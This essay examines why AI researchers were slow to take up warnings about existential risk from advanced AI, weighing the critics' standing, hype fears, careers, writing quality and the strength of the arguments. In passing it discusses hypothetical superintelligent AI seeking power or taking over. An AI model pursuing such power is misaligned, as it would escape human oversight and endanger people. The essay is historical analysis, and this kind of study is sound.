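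The Prospect essay illustrates what researchers expected from one another. Most work at a major AI conference was technical progress, such as a better algorithm for an established problem. The author's own introductory course spent a little time on philosophy before moving on to material that students could use to write programs. After Bostrom spoke at the AAAI conference in Phoenix in February 2016, Oren Etzioni drew supportive laughter on a panel by saying that the talk was blissfully devoid of data, though he acknowledged that this was inherent in the problem.

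Bengio similarly says that AI researchers are trained to run many experiments before they draw a conclusion, but nobody has experience with machines more capable than people. Krueger writes in *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 comment piece for *New Scientist*, that no safe experiment can definitively show whether an AI system will kill everyone.

Smaller experiments were possible, though. The vase test that *Concrete Problems* suggested needed only a grid with one square marked "vase", not a superintelligence or even a robot. Researchers had trained simple programs on similar grids since the 1990s. The outsiders did not build the test, and the people who could have built it in a week had no reason to think it was worth the time.

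In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) list four historical factors that might explain why so little technical writing discussed existential risk from AI. One is that most of the relevant work also applies to smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it in terms of those. A researcher who was privately worried about extinction might still have written about a robot breaking a vase. If so, counting papers that mention extinction would understate the response, at least after 2016.

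Another factor they give is that human survival involves so many people that no single researcher can easily pursue it. A researcher who improves speech recognition gets a paper and perhaps a job offer, but one who makes extinction slightly less likely gets no visible benefit. If this was the main obstacle, researchers should have responded to grants that paid them to work on safety. They did apply for the Future of Life Institute's grants in 2015, but newspapers had by then covered the subject heavily for months, so the publicity may also explain their interest.

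### Outsiders in unfamiliar places

There is plenty of testimony that the standing of the people giving the warnings mattered. Prospect reported that after Bostrom's talk in Phoenix, a number of researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave him credibility he did not deserve. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, compared academics' distrust of the existential-risk community to the suspicion people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". If the warnings failed because of who gave them, the same warning should have done better when it came from somebody the field respected.

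Where the outsiders published also mattered. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe that a discipline's boundaries affect what researchers are expected to read and which trends they take seriously. In 2010, a machine-learning researcher could ignore the AGI conferences more easily than a prominent NIPS paper, because following those conferences was not part of the job.

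Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues give a more general account in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They describe the people who work on existential risk from AI as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They study four activities that sustain it: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

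Different standards of evidence help to explain how two groups of intelligent people could argue for years and learn little from each other. People who regularly make and compare forecasts regard a careful estimate of when AGI will arrive as a contribution to knowledge, but people who settle disputes by running rival programs on the same data may see it as an opinion with a number attached, and not as evidence at all.

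But Ahmed was mostly studying a later period. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she recalls noticing a tightly clustered community that was not necessarily mainstream. She began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the community's causes. She wanted to know why its ideas were spreading so quickly, rather than why they had once spread so slowly.

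Wiener's case is the main evidence against explaining the slow response by the critics' low standing alone. He was famous and published in *Science*, but his 1960 warning that the dominance of the machine "comes nearer and nearer", quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, led to no research programme. Good's warning did not lead to one either.

A researcher's standing in one area also did not always carry over to another. Russell had co-written the field's textbook, but Krueger recalls that the deep-learning researchers around him dismissed Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the hand-written approach that machine learning had displaced. Omohundro had a long record in computer science, but the AAAI panel did not discuss his paper.

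Critch and Krueger raise another possibility, that computer science had no habit of writing about the harm its inventions might do. They quote a 2018 appeal in which a group of computing researchers compared their colleagues to doctors who describe a treatment's benefits but not its side effects. If so, respected academics who warned about AI should also have struggled to get a hearing.

There is some evidence that reviewers resisted criticism of the computing community. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue that contains Ahmed's study, told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had found many of its papers too negative. Some of those papers attack the people who warn about extinction, so the resistance was not limited to one side of the debate. However, Metcalf was defending papers he had chosen to publish, and authors whose work has been rejected are rarely the best judges of why.

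### Science fiction and the fear of hype

The remaining factor Critch and Krueger cite is that the public first met the idea of dangerous AI as a science-fiction trope, and that sensational press reports put some academics off. Krueger recalls in his memoir that when newspapers took up Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Bengio said people were worried because they "read too much science fiction". The Prospect author describes colleagues' frustration that every other article about AI carried a picture from *The Terminator*. The outsiders' ties to the Singularity movement probably also hurt the reception of their warnings.

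The field began to engage with the warnings in 2014, when press coverage was more lurid than ever, which suggests that the association with science fiction was not the main obstacle. Krueger thinks virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by the coverage and discussed the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. The association seems to have damaged the argument's reputation while making it much harder to ignore.

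The Prospect essay puts more weight on the memory of an AI winter, which left researchers anxious to be scientifically respectable, so they avoided anything that looked like hype or lay outside science. Krueger, who is much less sympathetic to the sceptics, agrees. He writes in *New Scientist* that by 2012, after several hype cycles, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks.

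If researchers responded slowly because they feared hype, they would have rejected extravagant promises as well as extravagant warnings. The AAAI panel rejected both, treating Kurzweil's utopia and the fear of runaway machines as two parts of the same problem. This supports the explanation, because researchers who only wanted to protect their work from criticism would have welcomed the promises.

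There is less evidence that researchers feared for their funding. During the Phoenix conference, someone at another scientific meeting called for 10% of the AI research budget to go to studying AI's impact on society. *Prospect* remarks that researchers might not welcome this when money was tight. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) reports that some senior researchers, concerned about the effect on funding of a paper on deliberately malevolent AI, contacted its authors. Yampolskiy does not say who these researchers were or how many there were.

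Fear of another AI winter does not fit the dates well as an explanation. By 2016 technology companies were competing fiercely for AI researchers, so that fear should have been weaker than in 2009. Yet Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who ran research at two very rich companies, were among the most outspoken sceptics of the warnings. They had ample funding, though they might still have worried about the field's reputation because the funding depended on it.

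### Careers, companies and self-image

Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI was "a taboo topic", and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. He had just said that nobody was really thinking about it. The two explanations must apply to different researchers, because those who had never thought about the risk would not have been afraid to raise it.

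Krueger's memoir mostly supports the idea that researchers had not thought about the risks of AI. He had expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not really considered the matter, and he found that it was mostly the last. Over drinks, one of his labmates asked the table what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy, though the labmate had raised the subject without any apparent fear.

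The best evidence in the memoir is an email that Krueger wrote to the research group around the time of the Future of Life Institute's open letter in January 2015, because it does not depend on his memory. Bengio had circulated an article that criticised the letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with "the alarmists", and that the letter's research priorities were not urgent enough. He also recommended Kruel's interviews as a source of researchers' opinions. The discussion ran to 66 replies, of which Krueger wrote 21 and Bengio 11.

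Krueger contradicted his supervisor 21 times in front of the whole group and later became a professor at the same university, which is some evidence against a strict taboo. But he recalls that nearly everyone he talked to mocked him or called him a fearmonger, which might well have silenced someone less stubborn. People who kept quiet to protect their careers would have left no emails, so their number is unknown.

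Yampolskiy, one of the original outsiders, puts more emphasis on money. He compares AI developers to tobacco companies that denied the dangers of cigarettes, and argues that people find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe when their careers and stock options depend on it. This explanation doesn't fit the early years well, because the people with the most to gain from AI were not the least worried. Shane Legg had just co-founded an AI company when he named AI as his number one risk for the century, while some of the academics who answered Kruel put the danger near zero. Bengio recalls that AI research was mostly academic until about 2013. Commercial interest may better explain how companies behaved later than why professors were unworried in 2010.

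The role of self-image is harder to assess. Bengio writes that people find it painful to think they may have contributed to something very destructive, and that they tend to brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments. In TIME's profile *Yoshua Bengio*, he compared the experience to believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. In another interview with TIME, he said that people can hold inconsistent beliefs when it helps them save face or fit into a group.

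Bengio's explanation is believable, and it is to his credit that he applies it to himself. But the same motive can support any opinion. Someone who has spent ten years warning about extinction, and has raised money to prevent it, would also find it painful to be wrong. Bengio accepts that people on both sides may be biased, himself included. His own case suggests that the motive has limits. Self-image may have made it easier for him to set Russell's book aside, but when GPT-4 came out in 2023, he changed his mind within months, even though he had more to lose than ever before.

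### Writing that few people read

Critics often faulted the outsiders' writing. Goertzel could not find a clear argument for the "Scary Idea", Karnofsky found the institute's case vague, and Muehlhauser largely agreed with both. The institute had also withheld most of its technical work from 2005 to 2007.

Some of these habits lasted. According to Transformer, a 2023 post by Krueger listed the reasons AI safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual machine-learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

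Bad writing was probably not the main obstacle, because even a clear paper had little success. Omohundro's was clear, short and public by 2008, and he could explain it in ten minutes. Its critics had real objections, but most researchers never considered it closely enough to object, and few of Kruel's interviewees seemed to know it.

Yampolskiy separates sceptics who do not know the literature from sceptics who have seen only weak versions of the argument. Better writing helps only with the second group. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 researchers read a muddled paper and it persuades a quarter of them, or five people. A paper twice as persuasive would persuade ten, but the muddled paper would persuade 100 if 400 researchers read it.

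The outsiders' biggest problem was evidently that few researchers read their work. Their writing may have contributed, because people do not recommend a paper they cannot follow, and a paper in a machine-learning format might at least have reached some reviewers. But a better style alone would not have achieved much.

### Weak arguments

The simplest defence of the sceptics is that the arguments were weak. If so, people who studied them carefully should have rejected them too, and to some extent they did. Goertzel, Wang, Hanson and Karnofsky all knew the arguments well and disputed important parts of them. Even Krueger writes that he was never quite convinced that a superintelligent AI would necessarily want to take over, though he thought reckless or negligent people might build one that did. In his 2015 email he conceded that nobody had proved that an AI would seek power by default.

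The subject was also unusually hard to predict. Scientists can forecast some asteroid strikes and the course of global warming over long periods, but Prospect argues that nobody can do this for AI. Few people in 1935 would have said anything useful about the dangers of software, since Alan Turing's paper laying the theoretical foundation for computer science came out only in 1936, and the end of the century is about as far from 2016 as 1935 was.

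However, a sceptic could reach a correct conclusion through careless reasoning. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Nicholas Carlini recalls a dinner OpenAI held in San Francisco to discuss the implications of GPT-2, an early language model. He went as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but Carlini now thinks he was "right for the wrong reasons". The model was harmless because it was not very capable, and the people he argued against were also talking about what later tools might do.

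The same distinction applies to the researchers of 2010. Researchers who said that no existing system could do these things, and that nobody knew when one would, were right and had good reasons. Pat Hayes, who told Kruel that the probability of extinction was zero, claimed to know much more than anyone could.

Researchers could also have doubted the warnings without ignoring them. Bengio uses the example of the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who discussed the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction in 1939. Fermi thought it was about 10% likely and that the conservative thing was to play it down. Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Two people can agree on the 10% and still disagree about what to do. If AI researchers in 2010 had thought the outsiders had one chance in twenty of being right, they could correctly have called them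 probably wrong and still asked a dozen of their several thousand colleagues to check the argument.

Moshe Vardi of Rice University made the best case for waiting to discuss the dangers of AI. At the end of Bostrom's talk in Phoenix, he asked the audience to imagine that when James Watson and Francis Crick discovered the structure of DNA, everyone had talked only about how people could abuse it. Such talk would have been a waste in 1953, but biologists did stop to discuss the dangers at Asilomar in 1975, once they had learned to splice genes. Vardi's comparison therefore supports waiting until the technique exists, which depends on people recognising it in time.

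### Russell and deep learning

Yudkowsky wrote about badly chosen objectives in 2008, and most of the field ignored him. Russell made a similar argument in 2014 and got a hearing. Russell had a better reputation, but deep learning had also advanced a great deal in those six years, so the comparison doesn't show that his reputation made the difference.

A fair test would vary one of these at a time. History provides something like it, though the cases do not match well.

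| | Before deep learning succeeded in 2012 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Little standing among AI researchers | Yudkowsky and Bostrom: mostly ignored | Bostrom's book and his talk in Phoenix: widely discussed, often with annoyance |
| High standing | Wiener in 1960: one reply and no research programme | Russell: an open letter, grants and a favourable survey |

Bostrom and Russell addressed the field in the same period, and Russell got a warmer reception, which suggests that standing in the field made some difference. Bostrom got much more attention after 2012 than before, so progress in AI probably mattered too.

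Neither comparison isolates a cause. Bostrom wrote about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence, while Russell's best-known passage was about variables that a designer leaves out, a concern that is easier for an engineer to accept, whoever raises it. Bostrom's audience also grew because he published a book and Elon Musk recommended it. Wiener wrote half a century before the others, when computers could barely play checkers.

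The two causes may not be separate. If progress in deep learning made Russell readier to speak out, then that progress influenced other researchers partly through his standing, and it would make little sense to ask which of the two persuaded the field.

An experiment could have tested whether the critics' lack of standing or the slow progress of AI better explained the response. In 2010 somebody could have sent the same page to 400 AI researchers, half of them under Yudkowsky's name and half under Russell's. If 10% of the first group and 40% of the second had thought it important, standing would have explained the difference, because both groups would have seen the same AI systems. Nobody ran this experiment, and it is too late now because AI researchers have seen ChatGPT. Bengio's change of mind remains the best evidence that progress mattered more than Russell's authority, but he is only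 one researcher.

### Whether the response was slow

How slow the response looks depends on the starting date. The open letter of 2015 came more than fifty years after Wiener's article. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared eight years after Omohundro's paper but less than four years after the ImageNet result. Four years was fairly quick compared with the time AI researchers took to accept neural networks, even though insiders championed those and had programs to demonstrate.

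Calling the response "slow" also implies that researchers should have moved sooner. They had good reason not to believe the warnings by 2010, because the arguments had real gaps and no machine came close to the ones they described, but more researchers should have looked at the arguments. The AAAI panel spent several months on the long-term future of AI, and considering Omohundro's talk would have taken ten minutes of that time.
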